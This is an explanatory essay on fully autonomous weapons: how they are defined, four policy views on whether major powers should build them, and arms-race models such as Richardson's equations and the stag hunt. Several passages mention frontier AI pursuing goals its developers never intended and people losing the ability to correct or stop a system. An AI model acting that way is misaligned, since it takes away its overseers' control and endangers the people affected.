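# Arms races in fully autonomous weapons and their effect on later AI safety

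## What a fully autonomous weapon is

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Crude forms have existed for a long time. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes under whoever steps on it, as the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). A newer form is the drone with image-recognition software, which can search for a target that nobody picked out beforehand.

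*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026), a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that states developing these weapons expect them to save soldiers' lives, free up manpower and keep working where jamming cuts the radio link. Critics fear that armies will lose control of the weapons and kill people they did not mean to kill, and that nobody will be clearly responsible. The two sides do not always mean the same weapons, because governments have never agreed on a definition.

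### Selecting and engaging

The US military defines autonomous weapon systems in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), such a weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can override the machine but need not approve each attack.

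The Pentagon does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and world leaders keep citing an American rule that requires a "human in the loop", when no such rule exists. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has formally defined "appropriate". With some exceptions, three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and a panel of three must approve it again before troops receive it. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive, and this paragraph quotes the 2023 version.

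There was no agreed international wording until September 2026, when an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, adopted a "characterisation", which is looser than a definition. As quoted in legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it covers weapons and other components "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair stated for the record that the test is what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base the test on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

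People always do part of the work of selecting a target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari explains that before launch, humans choose the category of target, build the profile that the weapon will compare with what it senses, and set how confident a match must be. After launch, a fully autonomous weapon determines whether a particular object fits the profile. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Even if everyone agrees that they are lawful targets, the weapon must still determine whether the object in front of its sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

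The CCW group drew its boundary in roughly the same place. In the chair's reading, a weapon fits the characterisation if people give it a class of targets and leave it to find members of that class, but not if the attack's planners have themselves identified a particular formation.

### A matter of degree

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these questions at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree, though people want it to be a yes-or-no property. They think it is better to ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging its targets. Four examples illustrate the range.

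A piloted drone has almost no autonomy. An operator watches the camera feed, finds a target and steers the drone onto it. If jamming breaks the link, the attack normally fails.

A drone that homes in on a target chosen by a person is partially autonomous ("semi-autonomous" in Pentagon language), because it does not choose the target itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it strikes, as working this way. A person flew the drone for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive, when it could pursue the selected target without a data link.

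A ship's close-in gun can choose its own targets. The Phalanx, which the US Navy developed, uses radar to detect incoming threats and can fire at them faster than any human could react. Radar-guided guns of this type have been in service since the early 1980s, and more than twenty other states have adopted the Phalanx, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026). The Phalanx meets the "select and engage" definition, but it has rarely been a central concern because its job is narrow, it stays with the ship, and the crew can supervise it. The Pentagon doesn't require special senior approval for operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attack, provided that they select objects and not people as targets.

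The most autonomous weapons are drones that search an area and attack what they recognise. Israel's Harpy has been able to do this since the early 1990s. A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It circles, detects radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the drone aborts its attack. None of this needs modern AI, which is one reason to distinguish autonomy from AI. Russia's V2U may be a newer example. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described it as able to find, select and attack targets using on-board AI, without an operator.

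Judged by function, the Phalanx and the Harpy are both fully autonomous. They differ in how far the weapon travels, how long it operates and how easily a person can intervene. These differences matter a great deal for safety, but the definition does not capture them.

The line between partially and fully autonomous weapons is also unclear in practice. Under the Pentagon's directive, a partially autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's analysis describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether a human has still selected the targets if the swarm then hunts the tanks one by one across the area.

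A second difficulty is that the same machine can count as fully or partially autonomous, depending on how its owner sets it up. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and could carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The Pentagon's approach takes account of a weapon's intended modes of operation, so that arrangement can make the Altius partially autonomous. The CCW wording depends on capability alone, so under it the same drone might count as fully autonomous however its operators use it. Outsiders often can't tell which mode an army used. UN investigators reported in 2021 that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts took this for a fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer disputes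 that.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

People make other decisions before any weapon fires, and AI may play a part in those too. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish three stages.

Political and military leaders first decide whether to start an operation at all. A fully autonomous drone does not make that decision. (Machines could in principle be given a role in it. Creutz mentions Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack, as an example of automation that rests on preset conditions.)

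Once an operation is under way, staff officers decide what to strike. Some militaries now use AI decision support software for this, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets to commanders. US Central Command, for instance, used the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Horowitz and Kahn argue that these tools are not weapon systems, because humans decide whether to accept a recommendation and then pass the target to whoever operates the weapon.

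The weapon's own attack begins only after that, and the term "fully autonomous weapon" applies to this stage. An army can use AI heavily to draw up its target list and then strike every target with piloted aircraft, or it can launch a Harpy without using any AI at headquarters. Reports on military AI often fail to distinguish these cases. Creutz notes that international reports cite Israel's Lavender, an AI-assisted system for identifying suspected Hamas members, alongside the Kargu-2 as possible cases of full autonomy. If human officers reviewed Lavender's output and ordered the strikes, it is a decision-support system. It could still cause harm, because a hurried officer can approve a bad recommendation, but the error would occur before the weapon's own attack began.

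The separation may not last. Sari observes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, one node may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. The CCW group wrote of components "operating together", so a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely by feeding data into it. The group's earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which is a stricter condition. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts this.

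### The software on the drone

The AI on a searching drone is usually small and specialised. It typically consists of a compact vision model and a tracking program, fed by a camera. The vision model is a neural network trained on labelled pictures of targets such as tanks and trucks. For each video frame, it returns a list of boxes marking objects in the image, each with a label and a confidence score, such as "tank, 87%". The tracker follows a chosen box from frame to frame, and the flight controller steers towards it. A person picks the box in a partially autonomous drone, while a fully autonomous drone uses a rule such as "attack the highest-scoring tank inside this area". Moving from partial to full autonomy can therefore be a fairly modest change in software, although making the result dependable is much harder.

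A drone's vision model may have a few million to some tens of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It has to run on a light, low-power chip aboard the drone, because autonomy is often meant to keep the drone working after it loses its radio link. A frontier language model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, is at least thousands of times larger and normally runs in a data centre. It can write code, plan a task with many steps and hold a conversation. The drone's model can't do any of these things and has no information about the wider war.

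The two kinds of AI therefore tend to go wrong in different ways. A vision model may mistake one object for another, fail in fog, or misidentify a decoy as a target. Sari's account of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that matches its seeker's images against learned features of target types, shows another weakness, which is that these features are only proxies for the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. A vehicle's outline may show that it is a tank, but not that its crew is trying to surrender. With frontier models, researchers worry both about errors and about a capable model pursuing goals its developers never intended.

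Horowitz and Kahn conclude from this contrast that the debates over autonomous weapons and over frontier AI safety concern different problems. They consider it unclear, as of October 2026, what a language model would add to an autonomous weapon, and they warn that including one would greatly expand the testing needed to show that the weapon works. That seems right for present hardware, but it doesn't fully settle whether the two problems are separate. The company Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan and carry out multi-step operations, and the Pentagon fell out with the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 partly over whether the military could use a frontier model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. A race in one kind of AI could also affect the other without any shared software, through money, staff, testing habits or the rules that governments will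 accept.

### Arms races, security dilemmas and AI safety

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Two states may buy drones in the same year because both have watched the same war, or because drones have become cheap, without either purchase causing the other. To establish that they are in a race, one has to show that at least some of one side's build-up would have come later, or not at all, without the other's.

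The security dilemma is one explanation of how states can end up in arms races they would prefer to avoid. When one state takes steps to defend itself, others become less secure and arm as well, which leaves the first state facing the threat it feared. Suppose a government fields drones that search for targets in order to stop an invasion. Its neighbour sees that the drones could also be used to attack, and cannot verify the government's intentions. Autonomy may make the problem worse, because other states cannot see a software setting that determines whether a weapon is supervised.

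AI safety is the work of making AI systems reliable, aligned and controllable, so that they do not cause serious unintended harm. An aligned system pursues what its developers and users intend. For today's weapons, safety mostly means reliability and control. The Pentagon directive, for instance, requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or to break off or ask an operator for further input. For frontier AI, the concerns also include loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes.

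The obvious alternative to racing is restraint, a state's choice not to develop, field or export a weapon it could have. The value of restraint depends on what everyone else does. Does one major power's decision to build fully autonomous weapons lead others to build them too? Does restraint by leading states keep the weapons from armed groups and from "rogue states", a disputed label for governments that leading powers regard as aggressive and unbound by common rules? And does a race in these weapons push developers towards unsafe AI, both in the weapons and in more capable later systems?

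## Four views on whether major powers should build them

People who have studied these questions closely disagree about what a major power should do. Some want a treaty before the weapons spread, and others want their own country to build them first. The chief executive of Anthropic would wait until the technology and its oversight are good enough. A fourth group sees the weapons like any other military equipment, which needs testing and rules. Each position depends on assumptions, many about what rivals will do.

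### Prevent the race

In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had already signed it. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise the letter. The text is online as the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) and now has more than 34,000 signatures.

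The signatories thought the weapons were years away, not decades. They meant weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for people who match set criteria, and they excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones because humans choose the targets for those. They considered a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. The weapons would then become cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or scarce raw materials. Every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would eventually reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could get them for assassinations, repression or ethnic killing.

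The signatories accepted that using machines could reduce casualties among their owner's soldiers, but worried that this would make it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Chemists, biologists and physicists had supported similar bans on weapons from their own fields. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would provoke a public backlash and deprive the world of some of AI's benefits.

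Five years later, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, extended the argument to AI in general in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He was writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Some of them doubted that the issue mattered much.

Aguirre calls the governance of these weapons a dry run for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. In both cases, rivals who fear coming second tend to neglect safety, and the danger shifts from the systems' incompetence to their competence as they improve. A country can lose such a race by falling behind, or because the race leaves everyone in more danger. Aguirre thinks the weapons give governments an unusually good chance to practise cooperation, because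 most AI researchers oppose them and few companies yet profit from them. Avoiding this race would give governments a precedent, and some working institutions, for avoiding one over AGI.

He would class some small anti-personnel drones as weapons of mass destruction, since one person could use them to kill a great many people for an estimated few hundred dollars per death. He also expects autonomy to make war between major powers more likely. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. When these weapons fight each other, designers have a reason to make them faster and less predictable, until people can no longer intervene.

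Aguirre weighs this risk against the lives of the soldiers whom machines would replace. Suppose that machines save *N* soldiers in a war but raise the probability of a nuclear exchange from *p* to *q*, and that such an exchange would kill *M* people. On average, using the machines leads to more deaths whenever (*q* − *p*) × *M* is greater than *N*. Aguirre puts *M* at a billion or more and *N* at tens of thousands at most. On those figures, raising the probability of nuclear war by one hundredth of a percentage point would cause more deaths on average than the machines would prevent.

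His ban would start with small drones that kill people and have little military value for major powers. It would exempt most missile defences, and states would negotiate the rest. He does not ask any country to disarm alone, because the agreement would bind all its parties.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, makes a similar case. In *Problems with autonomous weapons*, it complains that large powers on both sides justify more autonomy by pointing at each other. It regards drawing a line now as "a fundamental test for our relationship with AI". It wants a treaty that would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. Since one party can block a decision in the CCW, the coalition's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) asks for negotiations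 through the UN General Assembly.

### Compete and lead

Supporters of rapid adoption assume that the weapons are coming whatever the United States does. Hill and Gerras (2024) say so bluntly in *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College. They grant that the moral case against military AI that would make lethal decisions independently may be compelling, but they warn readers not to confuse "we should not do it" with "we cannot do it". They argue that moral objections have a "dismal record" of preventing horrible weapons, and that states have done better at governing how armies use a weapon after it has spread, especially when both sides have it.

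The next assumption is that speed decides battles. According to a column in Fast Company, military leaders commonly believe that victory goes to whoever shortens the "kill chain", the series of steps that ends in destroying a target. Hypersonic missiles, drone swarms and cyberattacks leave less time to respond. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may therefore lose to one that doesn't, and competition may force the United States to stop requiring that approval.

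Harper (2026), in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*, reported a September 2026 warning from General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer. Caine said US formations must assume they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" while their communications are jammed and their movements constantly watched. Jamming also strengthens the case for autonomy. *Former Air Force secretary dives into the future of war* (Brest, 2026), a profile of Frank Kendall's thinking, describes the United States as a country whose long-standing military dominance is under threat and which could fall behind as autonomy advances.

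If all this is right, falling behind is a greater danger than moving too fast. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a 2026 debate at Harvard in which one team of students took the role of defending the Trump administration's AI strategy as a whole. The team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and moving first the most effective deterrent. It argued that too much was at stake for the United States to slow down while lawmakers wrote proper legislation. It did support limits on rivals, through export controls that would deny them American technology while the United States kept its lead. Some participants compared the contest with the Cold War, when American industry outproduced the Soviet Union.

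Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said in January 2026, "Speed wins; speed dominates." He was promoting a strategy under which officials treat obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks, Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also sees two decades of data from military and intelligence operations as an American advantage that no rival can copy. He still defines responsible military AI as truthful AI that troops use securely and within the laws that govern the department.

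Defence officials add that these decisions belong to the military, not its suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in March 2026 that he had come to see Anthropic's limits on its model Claude as an irrational obstacle. According to SecurityWeek, the US military was pursuing more autonomy for drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with China and other rivals that could do the same. Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" who would work with him on autonomy, because "someday it'll be real". He said the Pentagon was developing procedures that would permit different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

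Participants in the Harvard debate also argued that the military, not the manufacturer, should decide how weapons are used. They said that makers of rifles and artillery have no veto over how soldiers use their products, and that commanders and their lawyers already apply the laws of war under civilian control. In their view, a company that built its own limits into a weapon would be taking over part of that job.

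Supporters of this view expect little from a treaty. As the CCW's November 2026 conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Washington would probably oppose negotiations on binding rules. Campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of such rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. For someone who already doubts that rivals will hold back, this opposition is another reason to build. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

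### Build them only when reliable and overseen

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, objected to building fully autonomous weapons now but accepted that the United States might need them later. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but the Pentagon insisted that AI companies permit "any lawful use" of their models. On 26 February 2026, Amodei explained why Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

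Amodei shares much of the Pentagon's outlook. He believes in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. By his account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies with links to the Chinese Communist Party, and it has campaigned for strict export controls on chips. He calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and writes that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". In an interview that the Singju Post transcribed, he said democracies may come to need them because adversaries may have them at some point.

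His first objection is that frontier models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets. In the interview he said that anyone who has worked with AI models knows they have "a basic unpredictability", a technical problem nobody has solved. An unpredictable weapon could kill civilians or the soldiers it was supposed to support. Anthropic therefore refuses to supply a product that it believes would endanger them.

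Amodei is writing about frontier AI, the kind his company makes, and makes no claim about the much smaller models on most of today's drones. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop "entirely". In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the dispute to the difference between his definition and the Pentagon's broader category of autonomous weapon systems.

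The second objection concerns oversight. Professional soldiers exercise critical judgment every day, and Amodei does not think autonomous weapons can be relied on to do so without proper supervision. In a large army of drones, no individual soldiers would decide whom to shoot. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reported his warning that one person could command a huge drone force without the safeguards of a human army. More reliable software would not solve this problem and might make it worse, since a leader who wanted to misuse the army could depend on it more.

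Amodei concludes from these two objections that the weapons need better technology and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He offered to work with the Pentagon on research into reliability, but officials did not accept. He did not specify an acceptable error rate or describe the guardrails in detail. In the interview he said that people still need to have a conversation about oversight.

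Amodei claims for Anthropic only a manufacturer's right to refuse a use it considers unsafe. He accepts that the Pentagon, not private firms, makes military decisions, and he says Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. The government is free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic would then help with the transition so that no mission suffered. As far as Anthropic knew, its two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude.

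The Pentagon threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which it could use to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Scientific American quotes his principle of supporting national defence in every way except those that would make the United States "more like our autocratic adversaries".

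### Test and regulate them like other weapons

Kyle Bogosian, who writes for the same effective altruist readers as Aguirre, weighed the arguments for and against the weapons and judged that the weapons were more likely to do good than harm. Bogosian was not very confident in this judgment and thought a neutral verdict would also be reasonable.

Bogosian compares an autonomous weapon with the soldier it would replace, who also makes mistakes. No army wants a weapon that fires on its own troops, and Bogosian reasons that a machine that can tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones should also be able to tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. The Phalanx gun has killed two people in accidents. But Bogosian estimates that if the US Navy had put twice as many manually operated guns on four ships that suffered fatal attacks or collisions, about 2.5 of the 36 extra crew would have died. When a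 machine goes wrong, a court or a superior can still punish the commander who misused it, the technicians who neglected it or the company that built it badly.

Critics fear that governments will go to war more readily when their own soldiers are safe. Bogosian replies that if half of those who die in wars are civilians, full automation would halve the deaths in each war, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If three quarters are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. Bogosian considers even that unlikely, because governments have many other reasons to avoid war.

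Bogosian accepts that fast machines could make a crisis escalate more quickly, but argues that a government can accept compensation for a destroyed drone more easily than for a dead soldier, so fewer clashes might turn into wars. In a reply to Aguirre, Bogosian estimated that if automation prevented a quarter of the 87,000 deaths a year in conflicts involving states, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. A 10% increase in the probability of nuclear war would outweigh that gain, but Bogosian thought that assumption too pessimistic.

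Bogosian concedes that an arms race would be expensive and would probably increase the risk from misaligned AGI. Military work could also improve AI safety, because armies test lethal equipment to higher standards than most software has to meet, and civilian developers might adopt those methods. Bogosian worries more about the power the weapons would give governments over their own people. In Sudan and Armenia in 2018 and 2019, soldiers who broke with their governments helped uprisings succeed, and obedient machines would not have broken with them. Bogosian would therefore require the weapons to refuse to target their own country's people.

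Bogosian objects to campaigns that turn Western engineers and voters against the weapons before any treaty exists, arguing that such campaigns weaken democracies and give China and Russia less reason to negotiate. Bogosian does not object to seeking a treaty.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in their Council on Foreign Relations article that militaries have long used autonomy, but they do not assess whether fully autonomous weapons are good on balance. In 1916 the inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. built a light-chasing "electric dog" and promised that the idea would guide torpedoes to their targets. American bombers in the Second World War carried a bombsight that combined optics, a computer and an autopilot. In Vietnam, the United States dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges that people had chosen as targets.

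Horowitz and Kahn want rules that depend on how autonomous a weapon is, and they want weapons proven to work before they are used. They regard autonomous weapons and frontier AI as separate problems, and think that confusing the two has already affected policy: the Senate's draft defence bill for the coming year contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on military AI and autonomy. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, was more worried about generals trusting their dashboards too much than about killer drones.

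### Where the views part

The four views are closer on some points than they sound. Aguirre and Bogosian both reject one country giving up the weapons while its rivals keep them. Aguirre would let ships keep their automatic missile defences, Pentagon officials plan to vary a weapon's autonomy with the risk, and Amodei thinks democracies may eventually need the weapons. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what will happen if a major power builds these weapons. On several points, proponents of a view have given only partial answers.

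| | Prevent the race | Compete and lead | Build when reliable and overseen | Test and regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does one power's programme make others follow?** | Yes. If any major power pushes ahead, a global race is almost certain. | Rivals will build the weapons anyway, so American restraint would not stop them. | Adversaries may get them at some point. Amodei does not say whether an American programme would hasten this. | Bogosian thinks a race is possible but need not lead to war. Horowitz and Kahn stress that autonomy has been spreading for decades. |
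| **Can restraint keep them from rogue states and armed groups?** | Yes, if states agree on a ban before mass production makes the weapons cheap. | Export controls can slow rivals, but moral objections rarely stop a weapon. | Amodei supports chip controls against autocracies and does not discuss armed groups. | Bogosian doubts it, because terrorists could adapt civilian technology. |
| **What happens to safety under competition?** | Rivals neglect safety, and their weapons become faster and less predictable. | Delay is the greater danger. Commanders can match autonomy to risk. | Frontier models are not reliable enough, so a supplier should refuse this use for now. | Armies have their own reasons to test, since a faulty weapon endangers their troops. |
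| **How does this affect later AI?** | A treaty would give governments practice for AGI. A race would make cooperation harder. | Losing the lead in AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast. | Amodei does not address this directly, but offered joint research on reliability. | Bogosian expects some added risk from a race and some benefit from military testing. Horowitz and Kahn see a separate problem. |
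| **Is an agreement feasible?** | Yes, in a forum where no single state can block it. | Probably not before the weapons spread. Rules on their use may work afterwards. | Amodei takes no position on a treaty, but wants a discussion of oversight. | Bogosian doubts that states will give up weapons vital to their security, and recommends seeking a treaty only to people who still oppose the weapons. Horowitz and Kahn want rules that reflect how autonomous a weapon is. |

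## How one power's decision could spread to others

The signatories of the 2015 open letter expected a global race if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. The usual explanation, given in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, is that when one country develops a new military AI capability, others feel they must quickly match it to keep the strategic balance. But armies might also adopt autonomy because it is useful and affordable, whatever their rivals do. Both could be true, in which case it matters how much of one country's build-up is a response to another's.

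The economist Ron Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes two approaches that have shaped research on arms races. One is a pair of equations describing how each side reacts to the other's weapons. The other is a game in which each side chooses whether to arm.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His equations describe how the arms of two rivals, *x* and *y*, change over time:

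d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed of one country's build-up. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's stock of weapons, while *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own stock slows its build-up, which Richardson called fatigue. The terms *g* and *h* represent each country's reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's stock. Richardson thought mainly of grievances, but for autonomous weapons a shortage of soldiers would count too.

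Take two identical rivals whose cost terms and motives all equal 1. Their stocks stop changing when each reaches 1/(1 − *k*). If the reaction strength *k* is 0.5, both settle at 2. If it is 0.9, both settle at 10, although they have the same motives and face the same costs as before. At 1 or more they never settle, because each addition provokes one at least as large. (The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons mean anything.)

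Suppose that one country's motive doubles, perhaps because a new government is keener on the weapons, while nothing changes in its rival's own circumstances. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, gives the general solution. With a reaction strength of 0.5, the first country's level rises from 2 to 3.33 and the rival's from 2 to 2.67, so the rival matches half of the increase. With a reaction strength of 0.9, the first country's level rises from 10 to 15.3 and the rival's from 10 to 14.7, so the rival matches nine tenths of it.

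Under the same equations, if one country built no weapons, its rival would still settle at 1, because the rival's own motive remains. At a reaction strength of 0.5, half of the rival's original weapons were therefore a response to the other country's weapons. At 0.9, nine tenths were. Supporters of American restraint and supporters of American speed could disagree about the reaction strength even if they agreed on how many weapons each country has.

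Whether an arms race grows without limit depends on how strongly both countries react to each other. The race levels off if the product of their cost terms, *ab*, exceeds the product of their reaction strengths, *kl*. If both cost terms are 1, a race between a nervous country with a reaction strength of 2 and a calm one with 0.4 still levels off, because *kl* is only 0.8.

Richardson suspected that people who see a build-up often infer aggression (a large *g*) when the cause is defensiveness (a large *k*). He tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the level of spending, the points lay very close to a straight line, though there were only four of them. The line's slope implied that reaction was well above fatigue,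 which in his model means that the race has no settling point.

The result also depends on what countries react to. Richardson tried a version in which each country responds to the gap between the two stocks instead of the rival's whole stock. That version always settles, and the two identical rivals would stop at 1, the level each would choose with no rival. Richardson thought such rivalry had some effect but could not be the whole explanation, since arms races do occur. Governments that want a lead are harder to satisfy than those that want parity. Before the First World War, Smith notes, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which two rivals cannot both achieve.

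Richardson's equations leave out decision-making. He called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Adoption as a game

In the second approach, two states each choose whether to adopt fully autonomous weapons or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how one state might value the four outcomes in two well-known games, where higher numbers are better.

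| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Both refrain** | 3 | 4 |
| **It adopts and the rival refrains** | 4 | 3 |
| **Both adopt** | 2 | 2 |
| **It refrains and the rival adopts** | 1 | 1 |

Many people picture the decision to adopt autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by adopting them whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, adopting yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if the rival adopts, it yields 2 instead of 1. Both states therefore adopt and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a defence minister's choice between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment as a prisoner's dilemma.

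The stag hunt is named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Everyone would most like to cooperate, but each has to trust the others to do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival refrains from adopting autonomous weapons. Refraining is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so refraining is better only if *p* is above one half.

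The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether a state would rather be the only one with the weapons or have nobody own them, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether one power's decision spreads. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the rival was going to adopt the weapons anyway, so the first power's announcement does not affect its decision. In the stag hunt, a rival that would have refrained learns that the first power will adopt them, so it does too. Supporters of "compete and lead" reason as if states were in a prisoner's dilemma, while Aguirre, who wants a treaty that binds everyone, reasons as if they were in something closer to a stag hunt.

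Mutual restraint is harder to achieve in a stag hunt with more than two states. Suppose a state has four rivals, each with an independent 0.8 probability of refraining, and a single adopter removes the benefit of restraint for everyone. The chance that all four refrain is about 0.41, which is too low to justify the state's own restraint, even though each rival alone looks fairly trustworthy.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the fear of being exploited does most to keep states from cooperating. In the stag hunt above, refraining alone is worth 1. If it were worth 1.5, because the state could survive a period of disadvantage, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival's probability of refraining was above one third. If it were worth −7, because the state would probably be conquered, that probability would have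 to be above nine tenths. Jervis gives the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic.

A state that can withstand being exploited for a while can wait to see what its rival does. A country that already has the drones and vision software for autonomous weapons might remove the requirement for human approval within months of seeing a rival do so, and it would lose little by waiting until then. The argument fails if the country can't tell that the rival has done this, or if dependable autonomy takes years of testing that the country has not done.

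Repetition also encourages restraint. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a state that adopts today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. With the numbers in the table, it is in a state's interest to refrain if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one and its rival would respond to a single breach by adopting permanently. This again requires that each side can see what the other has done.

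Officials can also enter a race because they overlook an option. Jervis quotes a British memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, but that was still preferable to a Russian railway alone, so the memorandum favoured building. It left out the case where neither country built.

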